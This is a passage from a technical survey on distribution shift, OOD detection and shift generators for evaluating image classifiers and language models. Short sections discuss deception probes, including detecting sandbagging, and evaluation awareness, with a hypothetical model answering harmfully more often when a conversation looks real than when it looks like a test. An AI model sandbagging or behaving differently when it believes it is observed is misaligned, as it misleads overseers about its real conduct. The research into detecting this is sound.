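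Dragoi and colleagues point to CLEAR, a 2021 benchmark of how the appearance of everyday objects in photographs changes from year to year, and note that it, too, tests models on supervised tasks. Researchers could use dated photographs to test OOD detectors by treating newer versions of familiar objects as covariate-shifted ID data and kinds of object that did not exist before the cut-off date as OOD data. Both changes would then appear at their natural speed, unlike blur or fog added by software.

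### Limits of recorded history

Dated records depend on labels that arrive late and can change. The Android studies count an app as malicious if at least four antivirus programs flag it and as harmless if none do. They leave out apps flagged by one to three programs, which removes about 9% of the source collection and probably many of the hardest cases. When Haque and colleagues checked the malicious apps again, 5.2% of those from 2017 no longer counted as malicious. These were too few to explain that year's drop in accuracy, but a record with more doubtful labels could show a decline caused mainly by the labelling.

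Earlier decisions also affect which cases are recorded. The loan data contain only loans that a lender granted, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have behaved. If the lender relaxes its standards, the model will be applied to borrowers unlike any in its training data. The highway authority would create a similar gap if its staff labelled only the images that the detector flags. They would learn how many alarms are false but not how many novel vehicles the detector misses. They could estimate the number missed by labelling a small random sample of unflagged images.

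Researchers also filter records. Dragoi and colleagues looked for data that shifted visibly and on which existing methods did not already succeed. They set aside several collections of system logs because these showed no clear change over time. This is sensible for a difficult benchmark, but it probably makes serious harm from drift look more common in published records than it is. Kan and colleagues also studied malicious Windows programs and PDF files, and found less pronounced drift there than on Android.

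Several changes usually happen together in real use, and nobody can rerun the same period with one of them removed. Suppose a hospital replaces its X-ray scanner in the same month that a pandemic changes which patients come in. If a diagnostic model's accuracy then falls, the dates alone can't show which change was responsible. Data from another hospital that kept its old scanner would help, as would scans of the same patients on both machines.

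Even a perfectly labelled record shows only one course of events. Haque and colleagues repeated their experiments five times with different random seeds, which shows how much the results depend on chance in training, but not how the classifiers would have done if malware had developed differently after 2016. Choosing several cut-off dates, as Lee and colleagues did, gives more results, but a single event such as the arrival of 67 new malware families can affect many of them.

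A shift detector is hard to judge from dated records alone. If a record contains three major shifts and a monitor raises an alarm for all of them, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence, even if the shifts are independent. Its detection delay is also uncertain when nobody knows exactly when each shift began. The DNS jump in AnoShift, for example, is known only as a difference between two yearly figures. Measuring false alarms also requires a long stretch in which nothing important changed, and real records seldom come with proof of that.

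## Tests on language models

Chat services also keep dated records, but a language model's training data is harder to inspect than the roadside camera's. The camera's developers can look through every training image. A large language model learns from a vast amount of text that its developer often keeps secret, so an outsider can't check whether a request resembles something in it. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its benchmark datasets are OOD for the models it tests. To avoid relying on that assumption, evaluators have to compare requests with something they can inspect.

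### Three definitions of in-distribution

Suppose the highway authority offers residents a chat assistant for questions about local roads. Its developers took a general language model and trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on letters the authority answered in 2024. In March 2026 the council opens some bus lanes to cargo bikes, and by April many residents are asking about the change. On 20 April one of them asks whether she can ride her cargo bike in the bus lane on Mill Road.

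| Compared with | The request is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuning data | OOD | No letter from 2024 asks about cargo bikes in bus lanes |
| The declared use | ID | It is a question about local roads |
| A window of past requests | OOD against January, ID against early April | The question became common after the rule changed |

Each definition suits a different purpose. The fine-tuning data show what the developers taught the model to do, but an OOD request may still get a good answer because the original training text probably covered cargo bikes and bus lanes. The declared use determines which questions the assistant should decline, and applying it requires no access to training data. But a question within that use can still get a wrong answer, here because the 2024 letters describe the old rule. A window of past requests is easy to measure against, but one that keeps moving forward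 can hide a slow change.

### Held-out tests for text

The best-known early benchmark, BOSS (2023), compares new text with the data for a given task. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), it covers five tasks, including sentiment analysis and toxic language detection, each with one large ID dataset and three OOD datasets. For sentiment analysis, the ID data are Amazon reviews. BOSS measures accuracy, so it tests robustness rather than OOD detection. Another survey, *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), reports that on BOSS, models with better ID performance also tended to be more robust. Taori and colleagues had to remove the same effect before comparing image classifiers.

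Researchers can also shift text artificially. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing language models, includes 9,592 sentences made by altering the style of sentences labelled positive or negative. Some have single words replaced, such as "do" with "doth", and others are paraphrases that depart from the original by varying degrees. Like ImageNet-C, this test varies the size of the shift but has no time order.

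Detectors of machine-written text face a distribution shift every time a developer releases a new language model. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) treats the task as OOD detection, with machine-written text as ID and human text as OOD, because human writing is more varied. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) reports that an existing detector, ImBD, did well when its training and test data came from the same distribution, but that its AUROC fell below 0.8 on RAID, a benchmark with different human texts and language models.

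Such a detector loses accuracy faster when new models differ more from the one it was trained on. In *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), detectors trained on one language model's text recognised more of another model's text when a simple classifier was less able to distinguish the two, with a correlation of 0.755. This measure of distance predicted performance better for language models than for Android malware.

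### Requests that change from month to month

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested models on requests made later than the ones they were fine-tuned on. The requests came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users shared their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Seegmiller and Preum sorted the English requests by date and divided them into 12 "months". They fine-tuned three base models on requests from the earlier months, along with the OpenAI models' answers, and tested them on a later month.

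GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a version fine-tuned on data from every month up to and including the test month, and judged which were better. The researchers made similar comparisons between groups of users and between places. They measured how similar the requests were with MAUVE, which is near 1 for matching collections of text and near 0 for very different ones. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

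| Difference between training and test requests | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Time had a modest effect. With ties excluded, the model with newer data won about 54% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. Both the shift and the losses grew with the time gap. The test may understate the effect, because the two models' training data came largely from the same months. The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the share of comparisons lost across all three kinds of shift, not a 73% drop in quality.

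Requests differed less between user groups than over time, as measured by MAUVE, yet the models lost far more often when tested across user groups. One possible reason is that heavy users send the same template repeatedly, so the competing model may have trained on near copies of the test requests.

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) sampled about 1,000 Bing Copilot conversations a day from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% of requests to 49%, while text generation rose from 6% to 12%. Individual users hardly changed their habits, and most of the change came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. This is a gradual shift in the proportions of request types. A detector that scores each request separately might have flagged nothing, because lookups and text generation were both common from the start.

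Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat is a poor sample of ordinary use. It has many expert users and many automated requests built from templates, and some of its trends are the opposite of Copilot's. For example, requests for more complex research rose from 13% to 19% on Copilot but fell from 23% to 11% in WildChat.

Neither study tested an OOD detector. WildChat has the dates such a test would need, but a detector's false-alarm rate on it might differ from its rate on a typical chat service.

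### Probes for deceptive answers

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Researchers train probes to recognise deceptive answers, but the probes often fail on text that looks different from their training examples. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, describes probes that score AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but become very unreliable under shift. After training on examples in varied styles, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from training, for models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. Kumar concludes that the weakness came from narrow training data. However, this fix requires developers to anticipate what kind of variation the probes will face, and a new style is a smaller change than a new kind of deception.

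Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested probes for Llama-3.1-8B on three deception datasets absent from training. The probes seemed to rely heavily on surface features of their training set. To reduce this, the researchers split the activations into principal components, the main directions in which they vary. They used a language model to judge whether each component reflected deception in general, based on the examples with the highest and lowest values on it. Probes restricted to the best components closed 78% of the gap to an oracle on reports about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

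A perfect score on new topics can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on honest and false answers about 12 facts from one subject (geography, science or history) and tested on the others. Its AUROC was 1.000 for every pair of subjects. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

All of these results concern deceptive answers. A filter for harmful requests could likewise rely on the topics, languages or formats in its training data. It needs its own tests on unfamiliar ones, because good results from a deception probe are no evidence that the filter works on them.

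### Replaying recorded conversations

Developers can also use past requests to predict how a new model will behave. In replay, an evaluator takes real conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. The inputs are then real requests in their natural proportions, which a hand-written test can't provide.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They compared predicted and actual rates of up to 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For disallowed content, such as sexual or violent material, replay correctly predicted the direction of 92% of changes by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54% for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4,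 replay was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed.

Williams and colleagues also measured how much error came from changes in the requests. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations recorded with GPT-5.2 and conversations recorded with GPT-5.4 itself, then compared the rates. Changes in the requests alone would have produced errors of at most a factor of about 2.5, but the largest actual error was a factor of 21, for using web search as a calculator. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service.

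Older conversations are less reliable for prediction. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed WildChat conversations that were two to three years old. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11. For six categories related to agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains few of these newer tasks.

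Replay has the same weakness as adding a fault to a recorded drive, because the user can't react to the new model's answers. Developers can avoid this by simulating the user too. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations, 100 of which can run in under ten minutes. These tests caught faulty tool calls before release. But the simulated customers may differ from real ones, and the bank still relies on live tests to decide whether to deploy an agent.

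### Tests that a model can recognise

If a model can tell a test from real use, the test inputs must differ from real ones. The test is then a shifted sample, and its results may not hold for real use if the model behaves differently when it detects the difference.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 2% of conversations that look real to it and in 0.1% of those that look like tests. If 99% of test conversations look like tests, the measured rate is

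0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.12%.

If only 5.4% of real conversations look like tests, the rate in real use is about 1.9%, or 16 times the test estimate. Adding more test questions of the same kind wouldn't correct that estimate.

The shares in this example are close to those Williams and colleagues measured. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of these judgements seemed to be based on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. For replayed conversations, the share was within a factor of 2.6 of that for real ones. These figures don't show whether the model recognises tests unprompted or changes its behaviour when it does.

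In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each developer's family the newest model scored highest. As with held-out image datasets, incidental differences between the two collections affect these AUROCs. In a separate experiment on real transcripts, the model that wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and all the models rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use. The collections also differ in format. Chats make up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, so a rule that labeled every chat a test would have an AUROC of about 0.60.

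### SHIFT-JEV

When requests change, a model can decline to answer the ones it is likely to get wrong. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied this for language models that choose from a list of options, such as the department that should handle a message. Their method sets a limit on the error rate among answered requests:

R(τ) = Pr(wrong answer | r(x) ≤ τ) ≤ α,

where r(x) is a risk score based mainly on how uncertain the model is, τ is the threshold for answering, and α is the highest acceptable error rate. They choose the threshold in three steps:

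1. Use half of a labelled calibration set to fit the risk score and propose thresholds.
2. On the other half, test the thresholds from strictest to loosest. A threshold passes if the error rate is below α with 90% confidence.
3. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, answer nothing.

This guarantees an error rate of at most α with at least 90% probability. The guarantee applies only to a known regime, meaning a source of requests with its own calibration data. It also requires the calibration data and new requests to be exchangeable, so that their order carries no information. A gradual shift breaks this condition because later requests differ systematically from earlier ones. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they measured how often the error rate exceeded α.

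They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on four public datasets of news topics, sentiment, yes-or-no questions and science questions, which served as the ID data. The shifted data included banking requests, financial news, exam questions, changed proportions of news topics and requests that fitted none of the options. The table covers nine kinds of shifted data with three training runs each, at α = 10%:

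| Rule for answering | Answered, 0.6B model | Limit exceeded | Answered, 4B model | Limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability | 43% | 15 of 27 | 56% | 5 of 27 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 54% | 14 of 27 | 74% | 9 of 27 |
| Learned uncertainty score | 38% | 5 of 27 | 56% | 3 of 27 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33% | 4 of 27 | 60% | 6 of 27 |

The conformal prediction rule builds a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and it answers only when the set has one option. It often exceeded the error limit because its guarantee covers how often the sets contain the right option, not the error rate among the requests it answers.

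On the smaller model, the learned score did much better than the highest probability. The full method adds other signals and a stricter threshold for unfamiliar requests, but it was no better overall than the learned score alone. If the guarantee had applied to all 27 tests, up to about three failures would have been unsurprising, so the better rules came fairly close. But results were much worse on some shifts. With the learned score, 27% of the smaller model's answers to the exam questions were wrong, nearly three times the limit.

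A stricter error limit requires more calibration data. Even with no errors, certifying an error rate below 5% takes 45 answered calibration examples. At that limit, the full method answered no ID requests in five of six runs.

Saeed and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could detect the shifts in streams of 200 ID requests followed by 200 from a shifted source. The table shows the share of streams with an alarm for the 0.6B model:

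| Monitor | New subject | Requests fitting no option | Changed proportions | Altered options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on highest probability | 98% | 98% | 0% | 34% |
| CUSUM on nearest-neighbour distance | 97% | 98% | 0% | 1% |
| Test of predicted labels | 97% | 94% | 95% | 70% |

When only the proportions change, each request still looks normal, so monitors based on confidence or distance have nothing to detect. The third monitor compares the frequency of each predicted label with its usual frequency. It detected such a change after about 37 requests, and the same approach might also work for the changes that Hicke and Tomlinson found in Copilot.

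Every shift in these streams starts abruptly. Saeed and colleagues varied the share of shifted requests between streams, from 25% to 100%, but the share doesn't rise within a stream. They set the monitors to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of unshifted streams, and some monitors exceeded this rate on new data. If the unshifted streams are also 400 requests long, even a monitor with a 5% rate would raise about one false alarm a day on a service that gets 10,000 requests a day.

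The last part of the method updates the model when labelled data from a new regime arrive. It keeps an update only if accuracy improves significantly on 80 new examples and falls by no more than 5 percentage points on old ones. For each of two candidate updates, the chance of accepting it when it doesn't help is at most 10%. After four rounds of new data, the 0.6B model averaged 70.5% accuracy, against 68.1% for the best alternative. Most of the gain came from the training method, which includes training on stored examples from earlier regimes.

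With the 4B model, SHIFT-JEV reached 79.9%, slightly below all five alternatives, which scored 80.3% to 81.2%. It rejected a useful update on financial news because 80 examples were too few to confirm a gain of 2.5 to 7.5 points. Saeed and colleagues revised the design after earlier versions failed on the same benchmark, so results on unfamiliar data may be worse.

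## What a realistic shift generator would have to represent

A shift generator simulates shifts from specified settings, such as how much fog to add or how quickly a new kind of vehicle spreads. The failures of earlier tests suggest what a generator needs before its results could predict how a detector will behave on a real road. Researchers have stated some of these requirements, while others are inferences from their results.

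### Requirements from measured failures

A generator should let several changes occur together. This is an inference from the gap Dünkel and colleagues found between generated weather and real photographs, which may contain difficulties besides weather. They, however, regard isolating the weather as a strength.

The rate, order and recurrence of changes matter too. Press and colleagues state that tests should include smooth changes at various speeds, such as dust building up on a camera. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) simulates drives in which a clear day turns to night, rain, fog or cloud and then back again. Updating a model with Tent during these drives improved its accuracy in the new conditions, but the model did not regain its original accuracy when the clear day returned. A stream that ended at night would not reveal this loss. Slower changes also required a lower learning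 rate.

There is less direct evidence about correlation between successive inputs. *CaDrift* states that real streams often have it and that most generators of drifting data draw each input independently. The effect on an alarm is easy to calculate. Suppose each score has a correlation of ρ with the score before it, ρ² with the one before that, and so on. The variance of the average of many scores is then about

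(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

times as large as for independent scores. If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 3, so 1,000 images provide only as much information as about 333 independent ones. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations, which would be 3.2 standard errors above normal with 1,000 independent scores, is then only 1.8 above it.

A generator also has to control how common each class is. Kan and colleagues state this requirement for malware, and the SHIFT-JEV tests showed that some monitors completely miss a change in class proportions. The generator also has to keep the share of novel inputs small and vary it over time, though this requirement is an inference from how strongly alarm precision depends on that share.

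A generator that produces only a fixed stream of inputs and labels leaves out changes in labelling rules, such as the rule for pick-up trucks, and feedback from the system's actions. Mittag and colleagues state that feedback must be represented, but the requirement to represent changes in labelling rules is an inference.

Severity should correspond to something an operator can measure. A setting in CNS-Bench doesn't guarantee a visible shift, and Mittag and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1 means something different for each fault. *NeurBench* (2025), a benchmark for database software that uses machine learning, instead bases its drift on real drifts and makes the amount measurable and controllable. By inference, applying this principle to cameras would mean setting fog by visibility in metres and dust by the share of light it blocks.

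Finally, generated images should still show their class and contain no trace of the generator. Dünkel and colleagues state the first requirement and filtered their images to meet it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) states the second for detectors of fake media. Real and generated samples need comparable content, encoding and processing, or a detector can separate them by a detail such as file compression. An OOD detector could likewise appear to detect generated fog when it is actually detecting such a detail.

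### A general form

One formula can represent many of these requirements. It describes how often each image x appears at time t:

p_t(x) = (1 − π_t) Σ_y ∫ p(x|y,z) p_t(y|z) p_t(z) dz + π_t q_t(x).

The terms are:

- z, the state of the environment, such as the light, the weather, the dust on the lens and the camera model
- p_t(z), how common each state is at time t
- p_t(y|z), how common each known class y is in that state
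- p(x|y,z), how often each image appears for a given class and state
- π_t, the share of inputs that are novel
- q_t(x), the distribution of those novel inputs.

The sum and the integral add up the contributions of all classes and states. To produce one image, the generator first samples whether the vehicle is novel, with probability π_t. If it is, the generator draws the image from q_t. Otherwise it draws a state, then a class conditional on that state, then an image of that class in that state. The novel distribution also depends on time because fog and a dirty lens affect images of cargo bikes too.

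Each kind of shift corresponds to a different term. Changing p_t(z) alters the appearance of known vehicles, changing p_t(y|z) alters their proportions, and raising π_t adds new ones. Changing p_t(z) can also alter the overall proportions. Suppose lorries make up 10% of traffic in daylight and 20% after dark all year. If 11% of vehicles pass after dark in June and 53% in December, lorries make up 11.1% of all traffic in June and 15.3% in December. A monitor that tracks predicted labels could therefore raise an alarm every winter, although only the share of traffic after dark has changed.

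The term p(x|y,z) has no time index, so the appearance of a known class can change only through changes in z. If z doesn't include vehicle age, the generator can't represent how cars change shape as new models replace old ones.

The formula doesn't include a measure of the shift's size. *TAFFY* (2026), which generates artificial tables of data, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shifted and original distributions. It treats a value of 0.1 as mild, which is enough to turn a 50/50 split between two labels into about 72/28. The winter rise in lorries produces a divergence from June of only about 0.008. But the divergence is infinite whenever a class appears that had zero probability before the shift, whether cargo bikes make up 0.01% of traffic or 20%. For novel classes, π_t is a better measure.

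### Adding labels, feedback and dependence

The formula covers only the inputs, so it leaves out concept shift. To add it, developers can have the generator record each vehicle's exact type and use a separate rule to convert types into official labels. Changing the rule on 1 January would then relabel pick-up trucks without altering any image.

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* proves that a change in how the label is determined leaves p(x) the same if the label affects none of the input features. If the label does affect some features, p(x) may change as well. For example, the official label of a pick-up truck has no effect on its photograph, so changing how trucks are labeled doesn't change the distribution of photographs. But a disease affects a patient's symptoms, so a change in what causes the disease can also change how common the symptoms are.

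Adding feedback requires the next state to depend on the system's last action a_t:

z_{t+1} ~ p(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t).

The symbol ~ means that the generator draws the state from this distribution. For a self-driving van, z would include its position and the action would be a turn of the wheel. Even a roadside camera has some feedback, although it doesn't control which vehicles pass. If an alarm leads a technician to clean the lens, every later image is different.

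The formula also describes each moment separately, so a stream with long runs of similar images and a stream with none can both satisfy it. The generator can add dependence between moments by drawing each state from p(z_t | z_{t−1}), so that fog at noon makes fog a minute later very likely. The class of each vehicle can likewise depend on the class of the one before it, which would produce lines of lorries like those leaving a warehouse.

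### A generator for the roadside camera

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass the camera each day, spread evenly between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The stream starts on 22 September, after the summer in which the developers collected their training images, and runs for two years. The settings are assumptions, which the authority would replace with its own measurements:

- **Dust** blocks an extra 0.05 percentage points of the light each day.
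- **Daylight** on day t lasts 12 − 4.5 sin(2πt/365) hours, with noon in the middle. It varies from 7.5 hours in December to 16.5 in June and repeats every year.
- **Cargo bikes**, the new vehicle type, rise steadily from 0 to 2% of traffic, so π_t = 0.02t/730.
- **The camera** changes overnight to a different model on day 500. The new one has a clean lens, so the dust starts again from zero.

| Day | Date | Light blocked by dust | Vehicles after dark | Share of cargo bikes | Expected bikes that day | Expected bikes so far |
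|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 September | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 91 | 22 December | 5% | 53% | 0.25% | 25 | 1,100 |
| 274 | 23 June | 14% | 11% | 0.75% | 75 | 10,300 |
| 365 | 22 September | 18% | 25% | 1.0% | 100 | 18,250 |
| 500 | 4 February | 25%, then 0% | 46% | 1.4% | 137 | 34,200 |
| 730 | 22 September | 12% | 25% | 2.0% | 200 | 73,000 |

About 73,000 of the 7.3 million vehicles are cargo bikes. A tenth of the traffic would include a tenth as many. These are expected numbers, and the generator should draw the actual counts at random. On a day with 25 expected bikes, the actual count would usually be between 15 and 35.

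Unlike the S-shaped curve in MOA, the steady rise has a definite start, so evaluators can measure detection delay from day 0. To count the false alarms that the other changes cause, they would also need a version with no bikes.

The changes are harder to interpret together than separately. Suppose the detector flags 5% of ordinary vehicles in daylight, 15% after dark, and 80% of cargo bikes. If we ignore the dust and the new camera, it flags 10.5% of all vehicles in December and 6.6% the following June. The flag rate falls by more than a third even though the number of bikes triples. Comparing each September with the next removes the seasonal effect, and the flag rate then rises from 7.5% to 8.2% and then to 9.0%. In the full stream, however, a year of extra dust might cause a similar rise.

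A simulation can separate these causes by running the same stream again without the dust. The developers could also change the camera model on day 500 but keep the old dust, to see which of the two sudden changes the detector responds to. Because the generator stores the state and vehicle type behind every image, evaluators can score the detector on one stream against several targets, such as new classes, any changed input or the classifier's errors.

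### Rendered scenes and driving videos

Producing the images is harder than setting the schedule. Simple corruptions such as ImageNet-C's fog ignore distance. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, designed 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth or three-dimensional shape of the scene. Their fog changes the colour of each pixel to

R e^(−βd) + A(1 − e^(−βd)),

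where R is the original colour, A is the light scattered by the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the thickness of the fog. If β is 0.02 per metre, 67% of the light from a van 20 metres away gets through, but only 14% of the light from one 100 metres away.

This formula could also tie severity to real measurements. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance over which 5% of a lamp's light gets through, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility, and a β of 0.02 corresponds to 150 metres. The authority could therefore take its fog settings from a weather station's records. Kar and colleagues instead adjusted each severity level until the average similarity between clean and altered images matched that in ImageNet-C, which makes the two benchmarks comparable but loses the link to metres.

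Kar and colleagues also compared their focus blur with 200 images made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual effects program. A model's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80. This shows that their method can imitate a more expensive one, but After Effects images are simulated too. For photographs without depth data, they estimated depth with a neural network. Errors on images made with estimated and true depth had a correlation of 0.79, so the method should also work on ordinary photographs.

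Full rendering gives more control because the software draws the whole scene. *PUG* (2023) uses Unreal Engine, a video-game engine, to make images with finely adjustable content. Its conclusion calls such data ideal for evaluation "if only it was closer to real data".

SHIFT, a driving dataset made with the CARLA simulator, adds change over time. In 600 of its sequences, one condition changes gradually and then returns to its starting point. These sequences come in three lengths, the longest 100 times the shortest, so the same change happens at three speeds. Several thousand other sequences have fixed conditions, with every combination equally common, including those that are rare on real roads. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but a realistic version would take the frequencies from weather and traffic records.

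Newer methods use driving world models, which are neural networks that generate video of how a road scene develops. *RealWeather* (2026) changes the weather in real driving videos while keeping the scene the same. It creates artificial clear versions of real bad-weather videos, so it doesn't need videos of the same drive in both conditions. The paper reports better realism and fidelity to the scene than earlier methods. *DriveCtrl* (2026) turns depth videos from SHIFT into realistic street scenes, so developers can keep the simulator's control over where everything is.

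A shift generator has to produce events at realistic frequencies as well as draw them realistically. *DriveOddsBench* (2026) examines whether driving world models are aligned with real-world odds. In the camera example, a generator that draws perfect cargo bikes but puts them in 10% of images would make a detector's alarms look far too reliable.

Small visual differences between simulated and real images can also remain. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), lane-detection models lost 2–5% in F1 when moved between simulated and real data. The paper suggests that the simulated scenes may differ in texture, scale or lighting. Adding a few real images narrowed the gap. The effect on an OOD detector could be larger, since a detector looks for unfamiliar images, while a lane model only has to find the lane.

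### Causal and tabular generators

Generators of tabular data handle the schedule better than most image generators do. CaDrift builds each input from a causal graph, so a change in one feature spreads to everything that depends on it. In a version for the camera, the date would determine the daylight, which would affect both image brightness and the share of lorries, so the developers wouldn't have to set the combination by hand.

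To make successive inputs similar, CaDrift carries over part of the random noise N from one input to the next:

N_t = ρN_{t−1} + ε_t,

where ε_t is new noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old noise remains. CaDrift can also replace a feature's value with an unrelated one to imitate a failed sensor.

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* extends the method by estimating the graph from real data, and classifies drift by the part of the graph that changed. In one of its examples, the sickest patients are the most likely to get a treatment and the least likely to recover. If the share of very sick patients changes, the statistical link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works as well as before. A monitor might detect this drift, but retraining the model to fit the new link could produce a wrong estimate of the treatment's effect.

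*Shaping the Prior* (2026) describes a generator with separate switches for hidden common causes, covariate shift, and drift over time (including seasonal patterns and regime changes). Researchers can measure the effect of each mechanism by turning it off, which they can't do with dated records.

These tabular methods don't produce photographs, so a developer could use a causal generator to choose the state z and the vehicle for each moment, and an image generator to draw the picture. The image generator would need to accept all the settings at once, including combinations that were rare in its training data, such as a dirty lens in snow at dusk.

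### How existing generators compare

The table covers the generators as their developers built or tested them. MOA is a toolkit, so some of its entries depend on which data sources a researcher combines. A dash marks a requirement that doesn't apply:

| Requirement | ImageNet-C | 3D Common Corruptions | CCC | CNS-Bench | SHIFT | MOA | CaDrift | OOD-RL-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
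| Changes occur together | No | No | Two at a time | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Gradual change over time | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | One ramp |
| Recurring change | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correlated inputs | No | No | No | No | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Changing class shares | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | – |
| Small, changing share of novel inputs | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
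| Changed labels | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| Feedback from actions | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Four faults |
| Severity in real units | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Images keep their class | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Checked | Assumed | – | – | – |
| No trace of the generator | Untested | Untested | Untested | No | No | – | – | – |

Some of the "partly" entries could become "yes" with little work. CNS-Bench's sliders can be added together, although the benchmark uses them one at a time. MOA can mix in a source of novel inputs, but its S-shaped curve ends with the new source replacing the old one. For the cargo bikes, a researcher would have to cap the new source's share at 2%. The fog formula in 3D Common Corruptions already has a physical setting.

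Feedback is harder to combine with realistic images. OOD-RL-Bench can run live partly because it has to update only eight numbers for its spacecraft at each step. A live driving test would need a new camera image after every action, and any flaw in that image could influence the next action.

A shift generator for the roadside camera doesn't need to represent every row. Feedback hardly matters if the lens is cleaned on a fixed schedule, and changed labels matter only if the authority plans to revise its categories. The share of novel inputs is essential for a detector meant to find cargo bikes, but existing generators cover it less than any other row except feedback and real units.

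### Testing a generator against a later period

A generator can meet all the requirements on paper and still give misleading results. Dated records make a direct test possible:

1. Split a record by date. For example, use two years of camera images to build the generator and withhold the third year from everyone who works on it.
2. Train the classifier and detectors, set their thresholds and fit the generator, all on the first two years.
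3. Generate many versions of the third year and run every detector on them.
4. Run the same detectors on the real third year, with the same thresholds.
5. Compare the ranking of the detectors, their detection delays and their false alarms.

The generator could fail this test by drawing foggy vans badly, or by drawing them well but predicting too little fog. To tell which happened, the developers can repeat the test after giving the generator the third year's weather records, cleaning dates and vehicle counts, but none of that year's images. If the results match only when the generator has these records, its images are good enough and its forecast was wrong.

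One real year gives only one detection delay for each shift, which evaluators can compare with the range of generated delays. Suppose the alarm for dust comes between day 80 and day 140 in 95% of the generated years. A real alarm on day 230 would be strong evidence against the generator, but one on day 100 would be only weak evidence for it, because a poor generator could give the same range.

False alarms are more informative because there are more of them. If the generator predicts an average of 12 a year and they occur independently, about 95% of real years should have between 6 and 19. In practice, false alarms may come in clusters, which would widen that range. Records from several cameras would make both comparisons stronger, if the cameras don't all share the same weather.

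*DriveCtrl* avoids two standard measures of distance between sets of images or videos because they can give large values even for two separate sets of real videos from the same dataset. Evaluators therefore also need to compare real data from different cameras or years as a baseline.

SHIFT has passed part of such a test. Sun and colleagues compared it with BDD100K, a collection of real driving images, and found similar rankings of models for object detection and segmentation as conditions got worse. They also compared methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, which is closer to OOD detection. The table shows calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, for a single network's softmax confidence and for an ensemble of several networks:

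| Condition | Softmax, simulated | Ensemble, simulated | Softmax, real | Ensemble, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 48.8% | 23.4% | 9.7% | 11.7% |
| Rain | 64.3% | 8.9% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Dawn or dusk | 43.7% | 18.7% | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| Night | 64.7% | 36.9% | 48.6% | 39.8% |
| Average over all shifted conditions | 45.2% | 18.0% | 18.4% | 17.5% |

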